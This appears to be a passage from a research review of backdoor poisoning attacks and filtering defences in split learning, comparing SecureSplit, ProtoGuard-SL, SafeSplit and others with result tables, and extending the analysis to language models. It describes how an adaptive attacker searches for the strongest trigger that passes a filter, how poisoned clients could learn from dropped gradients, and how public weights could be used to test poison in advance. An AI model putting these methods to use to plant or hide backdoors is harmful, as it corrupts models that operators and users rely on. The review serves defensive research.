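With three malicious clients out of eight, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose to between 87% and 99% without a defence. SecureSplit kept four of the five attacks between 4% and 7%, while the adaptive attack reached 14%. Colluding clients alter more of each joined vector, which should push poisoned samples farther from the centre and could make them easier to detect. But these clients can also plant a stronger backdoor with any poisoned samples the filter misses.

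Dou and colleagues poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of all activations, and SecureSplit kept attack success below 10% throughout. With pruning, attack success had already risen above 95% at a 3% poisoning rate. A clean-label attack poisons only the target class, so with ten equal classes, an attacker who poisons 10% of all data and identifies its targets correctly has poisoned every bird in the training set. A perfect filter would then remove all the birds, and accuracy would fall by up to ten points because the model couldn't learn that class. An attacker willing to be caught could use the filter to cause this loss deliberately.

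Varying the trigger strength from 0.5 to 8, around a default of 4, also made little difference, and attack success again stayed below 10%. Strong triggers are easier for a distance-based filter to catch. With the added-noise defence, the attack of He and colleagues succeeded about 85% of the time at strength 8.

### An attacker who knows the radius

The adaptive attacker in these tests knows Λ and the enlarged radius. For each poisoned sample, it searches for the strongest trigger that still passes:

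1. It starts with a range from zero to the original trigger strength.
2. It tries the midpoint and checks whether the resulting sample falls inside the radius.
3. If the sample passes, the attacker searches the upper half of the range; otherwise it searches the lower half.
4. It stops when the range is narrow enough and uses the strongest trigger that passed.

This assumption favors the attacker, since Λ and R depend on every client's activations in the batch, which no client can see. Even so, attack success was only 5% to 8% across the four datasets.

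Every trigger the search produces should pass the filter, so the low success rate probably means that triggers weak enough to pass are too weak for the top model to learn. The undefended rate of 79% is consistent with this, because without a filter the search ends at full strength. Dou and colleagues do not report the final trigger strengths, which would show how strong a trigger can be and still pass.

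The search is an incomplete test for two reasons. First, it assumes that a stronger trigger always lies farther from the centre, which UMAP does not guarantee, and because UMAP redraws the map for each batch, a trigger that passed in the attacker's calculation may land elsewhere in the server's. Second, and more importantly, the attacker changes only the trigger's strength, not its pattern. An attacker in the style of *Silent Poisoning*, which trains its activations to resemble honest ones, would search over many more possibilities.

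### How ProtoGuard-SL uses the labels

ProtoGuard-SL relies on the observation that poisoned and clean samples overlap in the original activations but differ in how similar they are to each class. For example, a triggered bird image may still lie among the birds but be slightly too similar to trucks, or slightly less similar to other birds than it should be. The server has the labels, so it can check each sample against what is normal for its class.

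1. For every class c, the server takes the median of its joined activation vectors in each position. The result is the class's prototype, p_c.
2. It describes each sample by a list of cosine similarities, one for each prototype: vₖ = [cos(Eₖ, p₁), cos(Eₖ, p₂), …]. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.
3. It takes the median of these lists within each class to get the class's typical pattern, μ_c.
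4. The deviation score is the distance between a sample's list and the typical pattern of its labelled class, sₖ = ‖vₖ − μ_c‖.
5. It ranks the scores within each class, converts the ranks to p-values and keeps the samples whose p-value is above a threshold α.

Suppose the only classes are birds and trucks, and birds typically have similarities of 0.95 to the bird prototype and 0.20 to the truck prototype. An ordinary bird with similarities of 0.93 and 0.24 has a deviation score of 0.04, while a triggered bird with 0.80 and 0.45 scores 0.29. This is close to the check that seemed necessary against BadVFL, which leaves some cats looking like dogs.

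In the *ProtoGuard-SL* experiments, one client in four was again malicious, but the poisoned data rate was 5%. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success, undefended | With ProtoGuard-SL | Main accuracy, undefended | With ProtoGuard-SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 92% | 6% | 80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | He and colleagues | 95% | 5% | 77% | 85% |
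| CIFAR-10 | BadVFL | 89% | 3% | 79% | 84% |
| SVHN | VILLAIN | 95% | 5% | 83% | 87% |
| SVHN | He and colleagues | 95% | 7% | 80% | 85% |
| SVHN | BadVFL | 94% | 4% | 78% | 85% |
| Bank Marketing | VILLAIN | 95% | 8% | 84% | 85% |
| Bank Marketing | He and colleagues | 93% | 5% | 82% | 82% |
| Bank Marketing | BadVFL | 90% | 7% | 84% | 86% |

The results were similar when the clients used ResNet-18 or VGG-19, with VILLAIN succeeding on 5% and 4% of triggered pictures. The comparison covers noise, two kinds of pruning and VFLIP but not SecureSplit, so there is no direct test of which filter is better in the vertical setting. The similar success rates were also measured at different poisoned data rates.

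An ablation on CIFAR-10 removed one part of the defense at a time. Without the similarity lists, VILLAIN succeeded on 41% of triggered pictures. When the server ignored a sample's relation to the other classes, VILLAIN succeeded on 36%, which supports the idea that a trigger shows up partly as an unusual resemblance to classes other than the sample's own. Removing the class-by-class treatment had the smallest effect, but attack success still rose to 23%.

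### The threshold sets how much data the server discards

The formula for the p-value in a class with n samples is

pₖ = (number of samples in the class with a score of at least sₖ, plus 1) / (n + 1).

The count includes the sample itself, so the sample with the highest score gets 2/(n + 1), the next gets 3/(n + 1), and the lowest gets 1. If no two scores are equal, the p-values in a class are these same n numbers whatever the activations look like. The server drops the samples with p-values of at most α, so it drops almost exactly a share α of every class.

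In a batch of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each class has about 500 samples. At the default α of 0.5, the server drops the 249 highest-scoring samples in each class, or 49.8% of the batch, even when all clients are honest.

The experiments thus imply a high false-positive rate, which the paper does not report. With 5% poisoned, a batch of 5,000 has 250 poisoned samples and 4,750 honest ones, and the server drops 2,490 in total. If the poisoned samples are all in one class and the server catches as many as it can, 249, it also drops 2,241 honest samples. That is a false-positive rate of 47%, and only one in ten dropped samples is poisoned.

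ProtoGuard-SL takes the name and form of its p-values from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make no assumptions about the shape of a distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes the standard use, in which a company with a collection of clean examples sets some aside for calibration so that it can flag later outliers without too many false alarms. In split learning, the server would score a new point against the clean examples rather than against the point's own group. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) explains that a clean point's p-value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the chance of rejecting it at threshold β is at most β and very close to β. A user would therefore choose a small threshold. An outlier far from all the clean examples would get a p-value near zero and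 be rejected even at a threshold of 0.05.

In ProtoGuard-SL, the server ranks each sample against a group that includes the poisoned samples, so the poisoned samples raise one another's p-values. If 250 of 500 birds carry the trigger and have the 250 highest scores, their p-values run from 0.004 to 0.501. At a threshold of 0.05, the server would drop only 24 of them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found more generally that contaminated reference data usually make the test too cautious, so it misses real outliers. It proposes having people inspect a limited number of suspicious reference points, perhaps 50, and remove the true outliers. A split-learning server cannot do this directly because it has only the activations, and no one can tell from a list of numbers whether a client altered it.

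### Why 0.3 fails and 0.5 works

*ProtoGuard-SL* tests four thresholds. The table shows the results for the VILLAIN attack, and those at a threshold of 0.5 match the main CIFAR-10 results. The second and third columns are calculations for a class of 500 bird images, 250 of them poisoned, assuming the poisoned images have the highest scores.

| α | Birds dropped | Poisoned share of the birds left | Attack success | Main accuracy |
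|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 29% | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 249 | 0.4% | 6% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 349 | 0% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 449 | 0% | 9% | 57% |

The figure of 250 is an inference. The attacks are clean-label, so they target only one class. If the 5% rate refers to all data, as the 1% rate does in SecureSplit, and all poisoned samples fall in the same one of ten equal classes, then half of that class is poisoned. A threshold of 0.3 leaves 101 poisoned bird images, while 0.5 leaves one. That would explain why attack success was 68% at 0.3 but only 6% at 0.5. Success fell similarly between these thresholds for the other two attacks, from 69% to 5% for the attack by He and colleagues and from 46% to 3% for BadVFL.

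This explanation has a problem, because a median resists outliers only while they are a minority. If exactly half of the birds carry the trigger, the prototype and the typical pattern could lie anywhere between the two groups, and honest birds would score as badly as poisoned ones. The true share may be somewhat under half, because an attacker that guesses labels will put some triggers on samples of other classes. Alternatively, there may be fewer poisoned samples, with many scattered through the upper half of the scores instead of ranked at the top. The server would then also need a threshold of about 0.5 to remove them.

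Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would poison 1% of the data, or about 10% of the birds, and a threshold of 0.3 should then be more than enough if the poisoned ones rank highest. The second would use Bank Marketing, which has two classes, so poisoning 5% of all data would also poison 10% of one class if the classes were of equal size.

Either way, the threshold has to be at least as large as the poisoned share of the target class, which the server doesn't know. The backdoor survives if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far discards honest data, and at 0.9 the model lost 23 points of accuracy compared with no defence. An attacker who poisoned well over half of one class would shift the median toward the poisoned samples, and on CIFAR-10 this would take little more than 5% of all data. The experiments don't test an attacker who knows how the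 filter works.

### Accuracy above the undefended model

Both defenses usually had higher accuracy than the undefended model, even though filtering removes training data, which should reduce accuracy. SecureSplit was higher in 17 of its 20 main comparisons and equal in two. ProtoGuard-SL was higher in eight of nine, by as much as eight points, while discarding half of the data.

Part of the reason is that the undefended model was under attack, and if poison lowers accuracy, removing it should recover some. The size of the gain is harder to explain. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, VILLAIN lowered the macro-F1 score on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 76.47 to 71.53. None of the eight other attacks lowered it by as much as one point, and the attack of He and colleagues lowered it by 0.09. Yet ProtoGuard-SL gained eight points of accuracy against that attack. The attacker in that test poisoned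 a fixed 5% of the data, and more poison does more harm, as Naseri and colleagues saw when BadVFL at that rate lowered main accuracy by 11 points. But He and colleagues had reported a negligible loss for their own attack.

VILLAIN also failed to plant a working backdoor in that benchmark. It succeeded on 9.99% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, no better than chance with ten classes, but accuracy still fell. Zhao and colleagues ran all attacks under one shared configuration, and they attribute such differences to the configuration, including the depth of the top model and the optimiser.

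Dou and colleagues' results suggest that something besides removing poison affects accuracy. In the test with three malicious clients out of eight, the undefended model classified 78% of clean pictures correctly under the VILLAIN attack. With trimmed mean as the defence, that rose to 82%, although the attack still succeeded on 86% of triggered pictures.

Discarding half of the data also affects accuracy differently in the two filters. In SecureSplit's ablation, the version that kept only half of each batch was one to four points less accurate than the undefended model. ProtoGuard-SL also discards half, but gains accuracy. It drops the same share of every class, which keeps the classes balanced, whereas a ball around one centre can remove many samples from some classes and few from others. This difference explains a smaller loss better than it explains a gain.

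The accuracy figures call for some caution. In both sets of experiments, the clients ran four fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Such layers treat a picture as a list of numbers and usually do much worse on photographs than convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. Yet the undefended accuracy was 84% in SecureSplit's VILLAIN test and 80% in ProtoGuard-SL's, while Cho and colleagues reached about 77% with the convolutional network VGG19 and the same number of clients. Neither 2026 paper explains how the simpler networks did better. Neither reports the spread between repeated runs, or the accuracy with no attack and no filter, which is needed to measure how much accuracy is lost to filtering. In the threshold table, ProtoGuard-SL's accuracy goes from 80% to 74% and then up to 83% as the server discards more, so the spread may be several points.

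### What the server has to supply

ProtoGuard-SL needs a correct label for every training sample, so it suits vertical split learning, where the server holds the labels, but cannot be used in the U-shaped configuration, where the server has none. SecureSplit's filter needs no labels, and Dou and colleagues adapted it to U-shaped training.

Both experiments used batches of 5,000 samples, far more than the 128 that Zhao and colleagues used for most of their datasets. On ImageNette, which has 9,469 training pictures, one such batch is more than half of the training set. Batch size matters because the filters rely on the majority in each batch. If 30% of all birds are poisoned, a batch of 5,000 will contain about 500 birds, of which about 150 are poisoned, and a poisoned majority is practically impossible. A batch of 128 will contain only about 13 birds, and by the binomial distribution most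 of them will be poisoned in roughly 6% of batches. In those batches the medians shift toward the poisoned activations, and the server keeps the poisoned birds and drops the clean ones. A server with small batches could store activations from several batches before filtering, but the clients' networks change between batches, so the older activations would not be quite comparable.

In ProtoGuard-SL, the server drops the half of the samples that are least typical of their class, and the same samples are likely to score badly round after round. In a hospital system, these could be from patients whose disease looks unusual. The model might get worse for those patients with little change in overall accuracy, and the published results do not break accuracy down in a way that would show this.

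The server must also decide what to send back for a sample it has dropped. If it returns no gradient, a malicious client learns which of its poisoned samples failed the check. The client could then adjust its trigger over many rounds without knowing Λ, R or any other client's activations. That would make the well-informed adaptive attacker that SecureSplit considers more realistic than it looks. Returning an ordinary gradient hides the decision, but the attacker's bottom model keeps training on the poisoned sample. Neither paper describes which option its experiments used.

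## 2025 and 2026: what the defences cost, and where the studies disagree

Any filter that removes poisoned samples also removes some clean ones, and the clean ones usually far outnumber the poisoned ones. Suppose a server trains on 50,000 samples, 1% of which (500) carry a trigger. Its filter catches 95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly rejects 10% of the clean ones. The server then drops 475 poisoned samples and 4,950 clean ones, so only about one in eleven of the dropped samples had a trigger. It trains on the remaining 44,575, which still include 25 poisoned samples.

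The table compares this invented filter with a more lenient one and a stricter one.

| Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples rejected | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Poisoned left | Poisoned share of what the server drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 400 | 495 | 100 | 45% |
| 95% | 10% | 475 | 4,950 | 25 | 9% |
| 99% | 30% | 495 | 14,850 | 5 | 3% |

The lenient filter leaves 100 poisoned pictures, which may be enough for an attack to work. When Naseri and colleagues poisoned only 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, their backdoor still worked on 61% of triggered pictures. The stricter filters discard honest samples. If no client is malicious, which is probably the usual case, the middle filter still drops 5,000 honest samples in every pass through the data.

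### When losing clean data matters

Losing a random tenth of a large dataset lowers accuracy only slightly, but the loss matters more when it falls mainly on one group. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 samples come from patients with a rare disease, and the filter rejects 60% of them because their activations look unusual. The server loses only 300 samples, but the model may stop recognising the disease. Even if it missed every such patient, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. This damage is easier to see in macro-F1, which Zhao and colleagues report instead of accuracy. With ten classes, failing to recognise one of them at all would lower macro-F1 by up to ten points.

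The defences for U-shaped training reject a client's whole turn, so wrongly rejecting an honest client does more harm when the data are uneven. Suppose ten clients each have 5,000 pictures and a different main class, at an IID rate of 0.4. Each client draws 2,000 pictures evenly from all ten classes and 3,000 from its main class. The client whose main class is ships then holds 3,200 of the 5,000 ship pictures. If the server rejected this client in every round, it would lose 10% of all the data but 64% of the ships. This client is also more likely to look suspicious, because no other client trains on so many ships.

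Sheybani and colleagues came close to this situation in their CIFAR-100 experiment, where each of 100 clients had its own main class. ZORRO passed over the newest honest model more often there than on any of their other five datasets, but main accuracy was only 0.41 points below that of an ideal defence. A rejected client could still contribute its data by training again in a later round.

### Several defences in one experiment

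Sheybani and colleagues give the clearest measurement of the trade-off by comparing rival defences on the same U-shaped system, with ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and two malicious clients out of ten. They include an ideal defence that always identifies the poisoned models. The noise defence clips the models at 1.4 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. "Frequency distances" is their adaptation of SafeSplit. The table also includes two runs of ZORRO with other settings.

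| Defence | Attack success | Main accuracy | Newest honest model passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.41% | 70.95% | n/a |
| Clipping and noise | 50.38% | 65.70% | n/a |
| Frequency distances | 12.22% | 61.51% | 86.37% |
| k-means clustering | 4.66% | 52.06% | 87.93% |
| ZORRO, default settings | 3.16% | 73.51% | 3.01% |
| ZORRO, list of 40 models | 4.84% | 58.99% | 17.61% |
| ZORRO, β = 1.0 | 0.00% | 23.58% | 89.73% |
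| Ideal defence | 2.82% | 73.75% | 0.00% |

K-means removed a poisoned model at every opportunity, but its accuracy was almost 22 points below the ideal. It sorts updates into a fixed number of groups, so it can flag a group as abnormal even when every update is benign. That may be why it so often returned training to an older model. On removal rate alone, k-means would look better than ZORRO, which removed a poisoned model at 94.66% of opportunities.

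With clipping and noise, the backdoor still worked on half of the triggered pictures, and accuracy was five points lower than with no defence. Noise also did badly on both measures in the tests of U-shaped split learning by Dou and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues.

Accuracy depends on more than how often a defence goes back to an older model. With a list of 40 models, ZORRO went back only 17.61% of the time but ended with lower accuracy than the frequency method, which went back 86.37% of the time. How far back a defence goes probably matters too, since with a long list a client can restart from a model many turns old. With β = 1.0, no adjustment pushes the oldest model off the list, so clients can restart from the same early model repeatedly.

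Each figure is an average over three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point between defences mean little. When Sheybani and colleagues repeated one experiment five times on each of their two servers, main accuracy varied by about 0.55% and attack success by about 1%. That variation could account for the gap between ZORRO and the ideal defence, but the gap between ZORRO and k-means is far larger. Sheybani and colleagues also report several settings for ZORRO but only one for each other defence, so the others might have done better with more tuning.

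The undefended attack varied much more. With the same default settings, it succeeded on 93.29% of triggered pictures on one server and 80.41% on the other. Sheybani and colleagues attribute such differences to library versions that initialised the random numbers differently. Two studies can therefore report undefended rates 13 points apart even if their attacks are the same.

### Two re-tests of SafeSplit

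Rieger and colleagues report attack success below 5% in every experiment with SafeSplit. Two later studies found higher attack success rates. Dou and colleagues tested SafeSplit alongside a U-shaped version of SecureSplit, using what they describe as Rieger and colleagues' configuration and attack. Sheybani and colleagues adapted SafeSplit to ZORRO's setting, in which each client compares the models on a short list.

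| CIFAR-10 | Rieger and colleagues | Dou and colleagues | Sheybani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers examined | Server's backbone | Not stated | Clients' head and tail |
| Updates compared at a time | 10 | Not stated | 3 or 4 |
| Tests applied | Frequency and rotation | Not stated | Frequency only |
| Trigger | Striped background / red rectangle | Not stated | Red rectangle |
| Attack success, undefended | 59.3% / 100.0% | 94% | 80.41% |
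| Attack success, SafeSplit | 0.0% / 0.3% | 32% | 12.22% |
| Main accuracy, undefended | 66.6% / 66.6% | 67% | 70.95% |
| Main accuracy, SafeSplit | 62.7% / 66.4% | 66% | 61.51% |

The 12.22% figure is weak evidence about SafeSplit itself. The adaptation leaves out one of SafeSplit's two tests and examines layers that hold 0.13% of ResNet-18's weights instead of the 99.9% on the server. It also compares at most four models, so two poisoned ones leave the honest models without a majority. With ten models and two malicious clients, SafeSplit has a comfortable honest majority. The experiment does show that comparing updates with one another works poorly when there are few of them, which supports scoring each update separately, as ZORRO does.

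Dou and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. They tested four datasets, and SafeSplit did worse than SecureSplit on all of them.

| Dataset | Attack success: undefended | SafeSplit | SecureSplit | Main accuracy: undefended | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 32% | 4% | 67% | 66% | 68% |
| ImageNette | 72% | 15% | 6% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| MNIST | 92% | 23% | 5% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
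| CINIC-10 | 87% | 27% | 8% | 65% | 60% | 67% |

The MNIST figure is weak evidence, because a clean MNIST model sometimes gives the attacker's label to every triggered digit by accident. But clean CIFAR-10 models scored between 3.71% and 10.5% in the tests described earlier, well below 32%, so some of the backdoor probably survived on that dataset.

Attack success with SecureSplit was only 4% in the same test, which is hard to explain if the attackers poisoned most of their data. Clients take turns, so a batch reaching the server normally comes from one client. If 75% of that batch is poisoned, as in Rieger and colleagues' default experiment, SecureSplit's centre lies among the poisoned samples, and the filter should keep them and drop the clean ones. Either the malicious clients poisoned less than half of their data, or the server pooled batches from several clients before filtering.

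If Dou and colleagues poisoned much less, they were testing SafeSplit against light poisoning, which its designers had not tested. Timing is another possible reason. In Dou and colleagues' other experiments, poisoning starts at round 80 of 120. If they kept that schedule, poisoning began when the model was close to convergence, and Rieger and colleagues found that the scores of honest and malicious clients differ least at that stage. A third possibility is the implementation, because published descriptions of the rotational distance differ and Dou and colleagues do not say which one they used.

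These explanations are guesses, but one experiment could distinguish between them by running Rieger and colleagues' own code with poisoned data rates from 1% to 75%, starting the attack both early and late, and counting how many poisoned turns the server accepts. Until someone does this, SafeSplit's near-zero figures hold for heavy poisoning that starts early enough to be visible, but they may not hold for light or late poisoning. Those figures and the 32% could both be correct.

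All three studies come from teams promoting their own defences. Sheybani's team shared members with SafeSplit's, so it had little reason to make SafeSplit look bad, but every team knew its own method best.

### Can an attacker get the knowledge it needs?

Studies of vertical split learning disagree about how realistic the attacks are. Zhao and colleagues argue that the standard attacks assume knowledge a client would not have. In their example, an insurer holds the labels and asks a wearable-device maker for data about applicants. The insurer does not have to tell the device maker what it is predicting, how many classes there are or what they mean.

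Each of the nine attacks in their study needs some of this information. Most need labelled samples from the target class. Others need labelled samples from every class, or the predicted probabilities of the server's top model. Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the task, and conclude that no existing attack remains feasible under it. They also report that attack success falls significantly when they remove the assumed knowledge.

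The stricter model may be too strict in some cases. An employee of the device maker could apply for insurance and learn the outcome, which gives the attacker the one labelled record that VILLAIN needs. Labels are easier to obtain when results are less secret, and many predictions lead to a visible decision, such as granting or refusing a loan. The argument also does not apply to U-shaped split learning, where the clients own the labels.

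Zhao and colleagues outline how an attacker without labels might proceed.

1. It groups the training samples into clusters that seem to share a class, without knowing which class.
2. It gives each cluster a provisional label and its own trigger, and poisons all the clusters during training.
3. After deployment, it sends inputs with each trigger and watches the responses to find out what each trigger does.

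They did not build this attack, and the second step would be difficult. When they extended existing attacks to several targets at once, the attacks mostly learned the most common class. On a dataset of satellite images, the replacement-vector attack by He and colleagues succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others.

A defence would also face poison spread differently than in today's attacks, which concentrate on one class. An attacker who spread poison equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 evenly over all ten classes would poison 1% of each class instead of 10% of one. ProtoGuard-SL relies on medians within each class, so it could more easily keep an honest majority. But the third step might give the attacker its chosen answer even if only one of the triggers survived.

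### The same attacks on realistic data

In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave the attackers the knowledge they need and tested how well the attacks work under equal conditions. Earlier studies had used different networks and training settings. Zhao and colleagues trained every system for 50 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, and used the same network designs for datasets of the same type where possible. They used CIFAR-10 and the five datasets from the VFLIP retest.

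Most studies measure attack success only on triggered inputs from classes other than the target. Zhao and colleagues also include inputs that already belong to the target class, and they average over every possible target. Any model that ignores the trigger therefore scores 100% divided by the number of classes, the same as the classifiers that VFLIP had ruined. With two classes, for example, a perfect model that ignores the trigger scores 50%, because it gives the target label to all inputs from one class and none from the other. The table gives this baseline next to the least and most successful attacks.

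| Dataset | Clients | Baseline | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.0% | 9.99% (VILLAIN) | 92.04% (LMP) |
| Satellite | 16 | 25.0% | 7.92% (BadVFL, Naseri and colleagues) | 100.00% (He and colleagues) |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 0.04% (VILLAIN) | 72.11% (He and colleagues) |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20.0% | 20.38% (BadVFL, Naseri and colleagues) | 98.84% (He and colleagues) |
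| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3% | 33.33% (BAEVFL) | 96.19% (LMP) |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 50.0% | 49.86% (BadVFL, Naseri and colleagues) | 99.97% (LMP) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attacks are much less effective than earlier work suggested, which is true of most attacks on most datasets. But the right-hand column matters more to a defender, because an attacker can choose its method, and on every dataset at least one attack succeeded on 72% or more of triggered inputs. The attack by He and colleagues was also the best on Satellite, where the malicious client supplied only one sixteenth of the top model's input.

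Under the shared settings, VILLAIN failed on other datasets as well as CIFAR-10, never scoring more than eight points above the baseline on any of them. When Zhao and colleagues could not reproduce a method's results, they contacted its authors.

Some attacks were also unstable. BAEVFL, an attack on encrypted vertical learning, fell from 100% success to 0% within two consecutive epochs on the Vehicle dataset and was back at 100% two epochs later. A study that reports only the final epoch of one run could therefore report either 100% success or 0%. The success of another attack, LFBA, depends on how well the attacker infers the labels. On Vehicle, making the labels 20% less accurate could cut its success by more than 25%, while on Satellite it failed even with perfect labels.

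### What this means for the defences

Zhao and colleagues tested VFLIP, three other defences built for vertical learning and four general ones. The table shows averages over all nine attacks on three datasets, for the undefended model and four of the defences. VFLMonitor compares the class predictions it draws from each client's activations. GBD looks for backdoors at prediction time. Of the other two defences, one adds noise to the gradients that the server returns, and the other rescales the activations it receives.

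| Dataset and defence | Attack success | Macro-F1, clean inputs | Macro-F1, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NUSWIDE** (baseline 50.0%) | | | |
| None | 82.80% | 78.08 | 49.36 |
| VFLMonitor | 60.11% | 76.74 | 73.24 |
| GBD | 71.76% | 74.02 | 47.85 |
| Gradient noise | 54.42% | 75.93 | 71.56 |
| Rescaled activations | 54.02% | 76.73 | 68.31 |
| **Vehicle** (baseline 33.3%) | | | |
| None | 73.68% | 83.70 | 35.66 |
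| VFLMonitor | 29.03% | 62.52 | 31.79 |
| GBD | 37.61% | 81.10 | 32.06 |
| Gradient noise | 57.22% | 82.71 | 53.69 |
| Rescaled activations | 73.75% | 84.66 | 42.50 |
| **PTB-XL** (baseline 20.0%) | | | |
| None | 49.48% | 41.86 | 27.80 |
| VFLMonitor | 25.45% | 25.40 | 18.61 |
| GBD | 30.05% | 40.51 | 26.28 |
| Gradient noise | 24.44% | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Rescaled activations | 48.15% | 42.56 | 29.94 |

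No defence works well on all three datasets, but the results are better than Zhao and colleagues suggest when attack success is compared with the baseline of a model that ignores the trigger. On NUSWIDE, gradient noise left attack success only 4.4 points above that baseline, lowered macro-F1 on clean inputs by about two points, and restored most of the correct labels. Recovery is easier there because the task has only two classes, so an input that does not get the attacker's label must get the other one. On Vehicle, GBD came within 4.3 points of the baseline with little loss on clean inputs, but the triggered inputs still got wrong labels, which an insurer would find almost as harmful as the attacker's label.

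The gradient noise that worked on NUSWIDE cut the classifier's macro-F1 on PTB-XL from 41.86 to 14.24. Zhao and colleagues explain that gradients differ in size between datasets, so one noise level can be too weak for one task and destructive for another. VFLMonitor has a similar weakness. It accepts a client's prediction that falls among the k most likely classes, and the choice of k strongly affects how many triggered inputs it catches and how many clean ones it flags. As with VFLIP's settings, a server cannot tune k by trial and error.

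These averages combine strong attacks with attacks that did nothing on a given dataset, so they cannot show whether a defence stopped the strongest one. A defence could lower the average substantially by disrupting six mediocre attacks while leaving the most dangerous one intact.

The benchmark does not include SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL, but its results affect how far the figures reported for those two filters can be trusted. VILLAIN is among the main tests for both filters, as it is for VFLIP. Because VILLAIN fails by itself under different training settings, suppressing it is a modest achievement. The filters' results against the attack by He and colleagues are more informative because that attack also worked well on realistic data, although the size of its activations made it easy to detect. Neither set of results shows how well a filter would work against an attack that is both effective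 and hard to detect, and Zhao and colleagues did not find one.

The filters' default thresholds have a similar problem, since most of the tests behind them used CIFAR-10. We don't know whether they suit hospital records or vehicle sensors, but experience with gradient noise and VFLMonitor suggests that some would need to change.

Zhao and colleagues note that their study covers only neural networks and tasks with a single label per sample.

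### Adaptive attacks, model size and language models

The strongest evidence for a defence comes from an attacker who knows it and has a reason to break it. In this literature, the designers mostly attacked their own defences. Cho and colleagues, Rieger and colleagues, Sheybani and colleagues and Dou and colleagues each wrote adaptive attacks on theirs, and Sheybani and colleagues also borrowed two attacks from federated learning. *ProtoGuard-SL* reports no adaptive attacks. Designers may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they missed when building the defence, and their paper benefits if their attacks fail. The re-tests of VFLIP and SafeSplit found weaker protection than the designers had, even with standard rather than adaptive attacks, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

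The models in these tests are also small compared with modern language models, which have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters according to Liu and colleagues' survey of split learning for such models. The largest tested is the WideResNet that Sheybani and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet, with 67.2 million parameters, of which the server held 66.8 million. Rieger and colleagues' largest has 67.0 million. Most of the test data are small images in ten classes, with a few tabular datasets.

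Language models are an important case because clients need a server's help with them most. A small company might want to fine-tune one, or train an existing model further on its own documents, but lack the hardware to hold it. In Liu and colleagues' list, no client data-poisoning attack is marked as designed for language models or tested on them. The defences described in this report all used images, tables or sensor data, although Rieger and colleagues name a large language model as an example of what clients might train with SafeSplit.

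The results might not carry over to language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position, and a server that received them could read the text. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it essential to calculate the loss on the client, as U-shaped split learning does. This protects the text, but the configuration also gives a malicious client the most control over what the model learns.

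The attacker may also know more about the server's model than Rieger and colleagues considered realistic. In the hardest of their adaptive tests, the malicious client had a copy of the server's backbone. Clients who fine-tune a public language model can download its starting weights, and some of the privacy attacks in the survey work because fine-tuning leaves the model close to those weights. A malicious client could use the public weights to test its poison in advance and keep the server's update inconspicuous.

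Some of the methods would need redesigning for language models. ProtoGuard-SL computes a prototype for every class, but in next-token prediction each token is a class, so there would be tens of thousands of classes, many too rare for a reliable median. SafeSplit stores one backbone per client, which takes about 450 MB for ten clients with ResNet-18 but would take 140 GB with a backbone of seven billion two-byte weights. The server could store much less if fine-tuning changed only a small subset of the weights, as many current methods do, but no one has reported whether SafeSplit's frequency and rotation scores would still separate honest clients from malicious ones.

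The studies also lack evidence from deployed systems. All the defence experiments simulated their clients, mostly on servers with several graphics cards. Sheybani and colleagues came closest to testing on a real device when they measured the memory that ordinary split learning used on a Raspberry Pi, without the proofs. None of the studies reports how often a defence raised false alarms over months of normal use, how operators handled a client that the defence kept rejecting, or whether anyone caught a real attacker. The false alarm rate would be the easiest to collect, because an operator could run a defence in the background and record what it would have rejected without changing the training.
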